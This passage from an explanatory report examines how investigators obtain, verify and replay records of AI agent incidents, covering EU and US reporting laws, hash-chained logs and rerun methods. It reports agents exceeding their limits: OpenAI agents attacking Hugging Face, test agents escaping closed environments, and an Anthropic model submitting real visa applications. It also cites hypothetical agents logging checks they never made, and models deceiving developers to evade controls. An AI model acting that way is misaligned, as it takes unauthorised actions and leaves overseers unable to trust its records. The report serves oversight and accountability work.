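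None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its developer significantly changes its design.

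### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises the outcomes that count as serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident counts whether the system caused the outcome directly or indirectly.

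A developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the developer and then the authorities.

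The developer must also investigate without delay. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities what it plans to do before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes. If the bank had built the loan agent itself, its engineers could test a new system prompt on a copy, but would have to notify the authorities before experimenting with the live agent.

This restriction is the closest the Act comes to preserving evidence after an incident, and it is fairly weak. The developer has to inform the authority but does not need its permission. Article 73 also does not require anyone to suspend the deletion of logs, so an investigator would have to rely on the six-month minimum retention period or make an early request. The restriction applies only to the developer of the high-risk system, so a separate company that supplies the underlying model could still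 withdraw the version involved, after which nobody could rerun the agent as it was.

The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73, with August 2026 as the starting date. But the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

### Agents outside the high-risk rules

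Paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, and neither are most kinds of coding, web research or customer service, so Help Net Security's claim that a developer's agent is "probably high-risk" is too strong. The manufacturer in the purchasing case would have no duty under the Act to log the run or report the payment. EU tax rules would require it to store the invoice, and its bank would have a record of the transfer. Those documents would show that 48,000 euros went to the wrong account, but the system prompt and the chain of thought could lawfully have been deleted by the next day.

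Some systems used for Annex III purposes are also exempt because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Help Net Security doubts that an agent that calls tools and acts on the results could often qualify for this exemption, and it is surely right.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Several of the 2026 breaches happened during tests that were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data, which does not obviously describe an accidental escape, so a lawyer could plausibly argue either way about whether the exclusion covers these breaches.

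### What the developers of the largest models owe

Developers of general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to many tasks, have separate duties. The heaviest apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires these developers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty.

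The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Developers can sign it as a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Their reports should describe the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm and, as far as possible, the root cause, including the inputs that contributed. They must keep incident documentation for at least five years.

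That is ten times the minimum for high-risk logs, but it covers only what a company has gathered about an incident, not transcripts that nobody has yet connected with one. If OpenAI had deleted the Medicare run after 30 days, the promise to keep incident documentation would not have preserved it, because the company had not found the breach by then.

The Commission also has a reporting template for these models. According to act legal, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies somewhat less afraid of reporting, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will use the report against them.

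OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments suggesting that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation, which leaves much of the inquiry to the company.

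### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train "frontier" models using very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

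The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers injury or death caused by a loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which MultiState (2025) gives the thresholds as injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

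According to GovAI, California officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known agent attack of the year, did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's frontier AI law. The state could still investigate and sue OpenAI, but it had to use other powers.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised findings each year.

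New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The legislature's original bill would also have required developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use, plus five years, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. Those records would have helped an investigator trying to rerun an agent. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. California doesn't require developers to keep such records, and the amendments appear to have removed New York's requirement.

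Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The law firm Akerman compares it to federal securities law because it makes companies disclose how they handle risks and leaves the public to judge the disclosures. SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit, which neither of the other two laws does.

### LaRoche's forensic gap

All three laws require developers to report incidents. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

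The text of California's law, SB 53, largely supports him. An incident report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A company could meet all four requirements in a page, without attaching a transcript. The law does not require the company to find the cause, suspend deletion or let anyone else examine the evidence.

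The law contains one retention duty. A company that removes trade secrets or other sensitive material from a safety document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years. This would help a regulator check what the company had claimed about its safety measures, but it would not preserve a record of what an agent did.

Companies may also create duties for themselves. A large developer's published framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company breaks its own framework. A company that promised to preserve every relevant transcript would have to do so, but a promise only to "review incidents promptly" would commit it to very little. LaRoche's gap is real, but companies can partly close it by writing specific commitments into their frameworks, and the state could press them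 to do so.

The Illinois audit could find poor record-keeping before an incident. But an annual audit can't replace an investigation, and the auditor may arrive long after a 30-day log has expired.

The table applies the EU and California rules to three cases, assuming that all of them are in force.

| Case | Must the company keep logs under the AI Act? | Must it report in the EU? | Must it report in California? |
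|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent pays a fraudster | No | No | No |
| A loan agent discriminates unlawfully | Yes, for at least six months | Yes, within 15 days | No |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No rule on raw transcripts; the Code covers incident documentation | OpenAI did notify the AI Office | No, according to state officials |

All three answers for the purchasing case are no, although it is probably the most ordinary of the three cases. Not requiring incident reports may be reasonable, since regulators don't want a report of every misdirected payment. The lack of a record-keeping requirement is harder to justify, because storing text costs little.

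### Does US federal law require a report?

CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found in September 2026 that no federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Older rules cover some incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there was no data breach or harm to consumers.

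An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October put pressure on this arrangement. A model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

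The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a disclosure process. The next day NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. The White House's demand may well persuade companies that want good relations with the government to comply, but it is not a statute, and a company that ignored it would not automatically face a penalty.

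### The Justice Department's memorandum

Federal prosecutors have more leverage. On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche sent them a memorandum on how to judge companies' use of AI. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that the memo covers companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's new official name for AI. In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) explains that the memo ties this name to an existing legal definition of AI, which could include many ordinary business tools as well as the most advanced models. The purchasing agent would almost certainly meet that definition.

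The memo came from a task force that the department announced in November. According to the National Law Review, its jobs included writing guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on evaluating companies' compliance measures.

Under the fifth of six principles Robinson describes, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of how the AI behaved and what part people played, including any instructions or warnings they gave and decisions they made. More detailed questions cover whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

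Under zero data retention, the model provider stores nothing. The memo says prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. Suppose the purchasing agent had paid an invoice that disguised a bribe. The missing copy at the provider would matter much less if the manufacturer had its own transcripts, approval records and payment logs. If it had kept nothing itself, prosecutors could reasonably ask why it had let an agent spend 50,000 euros at a time without a record.

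The DOJ memo creates no new duty. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its cover page, which says the memo does not require any particular "recordkeeping procedure". But prosecutors consider the quality of a company's controls when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms, so companies have a reason to keep records that no rule requires.

Poor records also do not prove a crime. According to Robinson, the memo accepts that unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and that weak controls do not establish a guilty state of mind under most statutes. Prosecutors can give a company credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Smalley quotes a passage saying that early detection and self-reporting are strong evidence that a programme worked.

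Robinson suggests watching how prosecutors treat companies that delete data to comply with privacy law. A European manufacturer might delete transcripts after two months because it believes the GDPR requires this, and later have to defend that choice to an American prosecutor. It would be in a much stronger position if it had written down its reasons beforehand.

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1519) makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records with intent to impede a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. The statute does not cover the routine, scheduled deletion of a transcript before anyone suspects a problem.

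### How inquiries obtain records in practice

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and made requests for information that month. Under Article 91, it can ask a model's developer for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information it needs to check compliance. A request must state its purpose and legal basis, specify the information and set a deadline. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

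The Commission can also evaluate a model, and Article 92 lets it request access to do so. This could help if a transcript left the cause unclear, because investigators could test how the model behaves. But they would need the right version and the original inputs, and Article 92 does not require a company to have kept them.

In the United States, an FTC official confirmed in September that the commission was investigating the AI industry. CNA explains that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include concealing a known security weakness or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. Its usual tool is a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

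These demands normally instruct the recipient to suspend routine deletion of relevant material, so the date of the demand matters. If the FTC had sent one on 30 September to a company that keeps transcripts for 30 days, the company could have stopped deleting that day, but its July transcripts would already have been gone. An FTC lawyer would do better to list the model inputs, tool results, chain of thought and access logs than to ask for "transcripts".

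Australia's parliamentary inquiry into the Medicare breach relied more on public questioning. Committees can get useful public admissions or commitments at a hearing, as when OpenAI described how far back its review of old tests went. But a hearing is a poor place to check a long transcript, and Australian committees can do little in practice to make an overseas company send a witness or hand over a document.

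Each of these routes also depends on someone knowing what to ask for. It would help regulators if companies had to provide an index of the relevant runs, including deleted ones. California and OpenAI have argued over whether the company was generally helpful in responding to the state's subpoenas. With an index, the two sides in such a dispute could argue about specific records instead.

### SAFE and the problem of confidential reports

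Compulsory demands are a poor way to learn about near misses, because the authorities first have to suspect that something happened. SAFE, a scheme proposed in August 2026, would let people in the AI industry report incidents voluntarily and in confidence. It is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA accounts of their own mistakes and other hazards. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA runs this reporting system because, unlike the FAA, it has no power to punish the people who report. An FAA regulation prohibits the agency from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported them to NASA within 10 days.

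SAFE has no equivalent legal protection. Its organisers could promise not to reveal who had reported an incident, but a subpoena might still force them to. An engineer who described a breach candidly could create evidence for a lawsuit against her employer, and might lose her job if the employer identified her. SB 53 protects some employees who raise catastrophic risks with the authorities or with managers, but it probably does not cover reports to a private scheme.

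Legislators could give SAFE rules like those in aviation. Even then, the exception for accidents and crimes would probably exclude something like the attack on Hugging Face. The scheme would be more useful for incidents that cause no harm. If the purchasing agent had skipped the call-back on an invoice that turned out to be genuine, nobody would have complained and no regulator would have asked for the transcript. A clerk who noticed the missing call might have been the only person able to warn other companies.

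## How can an investigator tell that a record is complete and unaltered?

Suppose the manufacturer answers a subpoena with a transcript of the purchasing run. The investigator did not see the run, and the manufacturer has a stake in how it looks. Before relying on the transcript, the investigator has to check four separate things:

- The record is *authentic* if it comes from the source the company names, in this case the agent's scaffold.
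- It is *unaltered* if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it.
- It is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that bears on the question.
- It is *true* if its contents match what happened.

A transcript can be authentic, unaltered and complete and still contain false statements. For example, the agent may have written "supplier verified" without checking anything. Cryptography is good at establishing where a record came from and exposing later changes, but it reveals only some kinds of gaps and cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

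### A chain of fingerprints

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The table applies this to four entries from the purchasing run, using invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the account number in entry 2 from 4417 to 9032, which would make it look as if the supplier had never changed banks.

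| Entry | Content as first written | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email: invoice for 48,000 euros, account ending 9032 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Supplier file: account ending 4417 | a94f | 51c8 |
| 3 | Tool call: pay 48,000 euros to account ending 9032 | 3d20 | 0f6a |
| 4 | Result: payment confirmed | e8b7 | b273 |

Nobody touched entries 3 and 4, but their fingerprints no longer match because each depends on the one before.

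Anyone who holds the whole chain, however, can recalculate every fingerprint after an edit. The new chain would be consistent, so an investigator could detect the change only by comparing the chain with an original fingerprint kept elsewhere. One original fingerprint would be enough, because if the bank had received "e8b7" on the morning of the payment, a chain ending in "b273" could not be the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, where a company that runs its own log still has to be trusted.

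### What has to sit outside the operator's control

A digital signature shows that whoever signed a record held a particular secret key. If the operator holds the key, it can alter the record and sign it again, so a separate party should hold the key. Write-once storage, which American brokers had to use for many years, likewise helps only if the operator's administrators cannot disable the write protection.

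The operator can also send fingerprints to outsiders without revealing emails or account numbers. A timestamping authority signs the fingerprint together with the time. A transparency log adds the fingerprint to a list that outsiders can check for changes. A public blockchain keeps a similar list without a single company in charge.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Companies that have agreed on an auditor in advance may find a timestamping authority or transparency log cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The researchers reserve blockchains for disputes between parties that never agreed on whom to trust. There are probably fewer such parties than this suggests, at least in Europe, where the law already presumes that a "qualified" electronic timestamp gives the correct time and that the data it covers is intact.

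### Two recorders, their costs and their limits

The Agent Flight Recorder, built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, links its entries in a hash chain, groups them into batches and publishes one fingerprint per batch on a blockchain. They tested it by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event, which has no later entry to reveal them, but the batch fingerprint detected those changes. Only publishing the fingerprints exposed a fork, meaning two internally consistent versions of the same history.

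Ordinary logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, while the full recorder took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. The recorder's time is trivial compared with the seconds a model call can take. Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both prices are projections from measured computing work and assumed fees.

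Events recorded since the last publication have no outside protection. At one event a second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes, but an agent that handles a few invoices an hour might take hours to fill one. The system could close and publish the batch immediately whenever the agent makes a payment into a changed bank account. Each extra publication would cost about a quarter of a cent at the projected price.

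Bindschaedler and colleagues describe several other limits. If an intruder takes over the computer, the recorder can protect earlier entries but cannot guarantee that new ones are genuine. An operator can delay publication, which outsiders will notice only if someone is watching for delays. If every copy of the transcript is gone, the published fingerprint proves that a record existed but cannot restore its contents.

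*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that can seal each run with three proofs: a signature that identifies the key used to seal the record, a timestamp that gives the time, and an entry in an append-only log that fixes the record's place in a sequence. These proofs are worth little unless they can be tied to something outside the record. Anyone can run a timestamping service and sign a false time, so NovaFabric labels a timestamp "unanchored" unless it traces back to an authority the investigator has chosen to trust. Sealing and timestamping are both optional. A separate NovaFabric ledger does not yet send fingerprints to any outside party, so it proves only that its own entries are consistent.

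Full capture added an average of 4.56 seconds to each run on a cloud machine, plus about half a millisecond per recorded call. The purchasing run took 17 seconds, so the delay would be noticeable but harmless. Checking a log of a million sealed records takes about two seconds because the software recalculates the log's overall fingerprint from every stored fingerprint. The project withdrew an earlier target of 200 milliseconds, which no release had met.

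In a separate evaluation, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that the system rejected all three kinds of tampering tested and recorded every model call and tool call it was expected to capture. But across ten test scenarios, it captured on average only about 65 per cent of the kinds of evidence each run should have produced, because it does not yet record some categories of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

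The builders of both systems ran these tests themselves, and neither test involved a real dispute in which someone had a reason to defeat the recorder.

### Who wrote the record?

A hash chain protects whatever the scaffold puts into it, including mistakes and omissions. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the scaffold is the only writer of the record. The study also had AI models and a panel of people read agent records. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made, and the two that were best at naming faults could not tell what a scaffold had left out. A transcript that gives a convincing account of a failure may therefore still be missing something important. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to deal with altered transcripts, as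 a later section describes.

The researchers then kept a second ledger of everything that passed between scaffold and model. Comparing the two records showed what the scaffold's version had omitted or added. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites a result from the same project in which a hash chain over the scaffold's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28.

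A scaffold's record can differ from what crossed the network even when nobody has falsified it. NovaFabric therefore intercepts calls as the software sends them instead of relying on the scaffold's description. However, software often retries a failed request, so one tool call can become several network requests. An investigator who finds two payment requests in a network log but only one in the transcript may have found a retry rather than a hidden payment. The bank's ledger would show whether the payment went through once or twice.

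Interception usually happens on the operator's own machines, so the best check is to compare the transcript with a record kept by someone else, such as a mail provider, a bank or a victim like Australia's Medicare agency.

The same applies to approvals. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. Company policy requires permission from a separate server, which has no record of any. The click shows only that the agent's interface logged an event under that person's account. If a clerk had approved the 48,000-euro payment, an entry in the payment service's log would be much better evidence than a line in the transcript.

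### Finding what is missing

When a recorder fails, it usually lets the agent keep working, because companies don't want a logging fault to stop their business. NovaFabric does this by default, but it also counts the entries it drops and seals the count with the rest of the record. If entries are numbered in sequence and a transcript jumps from 42 to 44, the investigator knows to ask for entry 43. The Agent Flight Recorder also links each batch to the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible break.

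Numbering does not help with an action that never reached the recorder, because that action was never numbered. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues do not guarantee that their system's records are complete. They suggest running the software that handles tool calls on secure hardware, which could prove to outsiders that nobody had modified the software. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it.

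A company can also disclose records selectively, for example by handing over three authentic runs and withholding a fourth. Numbering runs as well as entries would make this easier to notice. The Agent Flight Recorder gives each event a short index record, whose number, time and tool name stay readable even if the event's contents are encrypted. An investigator with all the index records for a batch can check them against the published fingerprint, see, for example, that entry 58 was a payment, and ask for its contents.

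To find actions that bypassed the recorder, an investigator needs to compare the transcripts with an independent log in both directions. Checking the bank's ledger for each payment in the transcripts tests whether the payment happened, and checking the transcripts for each payment in the ledger tests whether the record is complete. Suppose the manufacturer's March transcripts contain 31 payments and pass every cryptographic check, but the ledger shows 32 from the agent's account. The agent may have paid outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The investigator should next request the payment service's record of which program sent the extra payment.

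Zhao recommends that, before opening any records, an investigator specify the claim being tested, the policy and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. The manufacturer might claim that in March its agent requested a call before every payment into a changed account. One such payment without a request would disprove this if the log of call requests is complete. If that log is lost, the claim cannot be settled, because a request missing from the surviving records may still have been made.

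Confirming the claim is much harder, since the investigator has to account for every such payment. Zhao proves that a log written only by the audited company can never confirm it. The proof assumes that the company may omit an action but never invents one. The company could then produce the same log whether the agent followed the rule all month or broke it once and the company left out that payment. Signatures and hash chains can't reveal the omission, because they cover only the entries the company submitted.

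### Using a transcript in a US court

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a transcript needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what the party says it is. Rule 902(14), in force since 2017, lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually after comparing their hashes. The party then does not have to call a witness to prove the match.

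The certificate covers only the copying. Suppose the agent paid a supplier on 2 March, the supplier complained on 16 April, and a technician copied the transcript the next day. Matching hashes would show that the copy matched the file on the server on 17 April, but not whether the file had changed in the previous six weeks. An investigator could check that if a hash of the transcript had been sent to an outside party on 2 March.

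Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for a record generated by an electronic process. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, stresses that such a certificate establishes authenticity but does not assure reliability. Rule 901(b)(9), an older provision on authenticating the output of a process or system, blurs this distinction by requiring proof that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses whether to abolish the provision and cites a committee memo warning that doing so could make simple machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

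The committee has also proposed a Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. If the same output would count as expert opinion from a person, the party would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. After mixed comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to send it forward. It revised the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory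 Committee*, a submission from a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party alleging fabrication would first have to produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so the ordinary low standard would still apply if the supplier alleged that an engineer had edited the transcript by hand.

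Rule 707 would probably not apply to the purchasing transcript itself if a party offered it only to show what the agent read and did, since a list of tool calls is not an expert opinion. It could well apply to an AI model's analysis of the transcript, such as a finding that the agent understood the call-back rule. Investigators who use models to search thousands of transcripts should save the original passages so that a court can read them even if it excludes the model's conclusions.

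## What does it mean to replay an agent's run?

An investigator who trusts a transcript may still want to watch the run happen again. Engineers use "replay" for several procedures, some of which never run the agent. The idea comes from record-and-replay debugging, which programmers developed for faults that appear in one run of a program and vanish in the next. The debugger records everything from outside the program that could differ between runs, such as keystrokes, network data, clock readings and the order in which parallel tasks ran. It then reruns the same program with the recorded values, so the fault recurs every time and the programmer can pause just before it.

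Replaying an ordinary program works because it does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. An agent is harder to replay because its model can produce different text from the same input, and because the agent acts on mailboxes and payment systems that may have changed since the original run.

### Four kinds of replay

Playback means stepping through the stored record without running the model. Re-execution means running the same model again on the recorded inputs. During re-execution, the agent's tools can return their recorded results, run for real, or be simulated. A counterfactual rerun is a re-execution with one input changed.

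| Kind | What someone must have kept | Question it answers | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | The transcript | What happened, and in what order? | Did the agent read the supplier's file before it paid? |
| Re-execution with recorded tool results | Complete model inputs, full tool results, sampling settings and the model itself | Would the same agent do the same again? | How often does it pay without asking for a call? |
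| Re-execution with live or simulated tools | Inputs, settings and model, plus working tools or enough of their earlier state to imitate them | What would the agent do next, or has a repair worked? | What does it do if the supplier doesn't answer the phone? |
| Counterfactual rerun | The same as for re-execution, with each input stored so that someone can change it alone | Does this input affect the action? | Does it still pay if one sentence is missing from the email? |

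Recorded tool results can be used in a rerun only until the agent does something new. The original purchasing run contains no request for a call, so if the agent asks for one in a rerun, there is no recorded answer to give it. An investigator who only wants to count skipped checks can end the rerun there, because the request shows that the agent didn't skip the check. To find out what the agent would do next, someone has to invent the clerk's reply, and the finding then depends partly on how realistic that reply is.

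Investigators often don't need to rerun the whole task. By 09:02:24 the purchasing agent had read the email and the supplier's file but had not yet written its reasoning. Investigators could run the model a hundred times on exactly the input it had at that point and look only at its next step. They would have to leave out the recorded reasoning, which ends "so I will pay now". If they included it, the model would probably pay nearly every time, and the test would show little except that the model follows its own plan.

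### Two systems, two meanings of "mock"

The Agent Execution Record, the format that Vispute and Kadam propose, has three replay modes. "Narrate" plays back the recorded run. "Mock" gives a different model or prompt the tool results from a past run, then compares the new conclusions with the original ones at each step. "Live" carries out the original plan on today's systems, mainly to check that the problem is fixed.

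Vispute and Kadam designed the mock mode to test model upgrades. In their example, a company replays an old database failure to see whether a newer model would reach the same diagnosis. They plan to repeat this with 50 past incidents but have not reported results. An investigator could use the same method with the original model and prompt to see whether the agent repeats its mistake. By default, the software deletes records after 14 days, or sooner if more than 50 accumulate, unless someone marks them for keeping. The purchasing company's supplier took more than six weeks to complain, by which time the software would have deleted an unmarked record.

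In NovaFabric, "mocked" replay reruns the agent's software but supplies the model's recorded responses instead of running the model. This can help test changes to the software, such as whether a new payment check would have blocked the recorded tool call. Because the model doesn't run, the replay can't show whether it would propose the payment again.

Other labels are just as unreliable. In the September 2026 evaluation of NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili defined "exact" replay as running the original model again in the original environment. In the October report, "exact" means checking whether a run has what such a rerun would need, including a fixed random seed for every model call. A company that had rerun nothing could therefore truthfully say it had used exact replay. Investigators should ask which parts of a replay were run again and which came from the record.

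NovaFabric also has an experimental "intervention" mode for counterfactual reruns, in which an investigator changes part of the recording. A changed model response reaches the rerun program, but a changed tool result appears only in the output record. The purchasing agent received the fraudulent email as a tool result, so this mode cannot yet show how the agent would have reacted to a different email.

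In the September evaluation, Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten recorded runs in mocked mode. None called a live model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight stalled on network connections and similar steps because NovaFabric supplied recorded model responses but not recorded tool results. Its replay reports still counted the tool calls as served from the record, an error the project has since fixed. The October release can supply recorded results for many tools, but nobody has repeated the evaluation.

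A replay that reaches live tools could also send the fraudster another 48,000 euros. NovaFabric classifies tools by what they can change. According to the October report, a tool call without a recorded result runs live only if the operator has permitted that class of tool. By default, the replay also stops with an error as soon as it departs from the record. Both safeguards are sensible, but the second works best if the record is complete. At NovaFabric's standard setting, some tool results are stored only as fingerprints, which can't be fed back to an agent.

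### Why the same input can give different output

A model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The purchasing agent ran at a temperature of 0.7, so it might pay in one rerun and ask for a call in the next. A random seed, the number that starts the random choices, can make them repeatable if the provider lets customers set one and the operator records it.

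At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

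The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the main cause was batch size, not parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had believed. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects the order of its additions. The purchasing agent's choice of words could therefore depend on how busy the provider was at 09:02, which the manufacturer has no way to record.

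Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, though the company had not fully optimised the software. The method also doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of processor or with a different software version, so a provider that wants to offer exact reruns has to keep track of both.

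Small differences matter because an agent's later text builds on its earlier text. If each token has a probability p of diverging from the original, the chance that a run of n tokens matches throughout is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 0.01 per cent chance per token and a run of 20,000 tokens:

(1 − 0.0001)²⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

So even at that error rate, only about 14 per cent of reruns would match to the end. The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to diverge, whereas real divergences cluster where two words are almost equally probable. The assumed rate may also be too low. It implies that a 1,000-token answer would match about 90 per cent of the time, but in the Feynman test two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8 per cent of the time.

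However, different wording does not always lead to a different action. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and a payment is the same whether the agent wrote "I will pay now" or "I'll pay this now". Investigators should therefore compare what the agent did before comparing its wording. Software can help line up the two runs. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation, NovaFabric's comparison tool located all 140 changes deliberately introduced into recorded runs.

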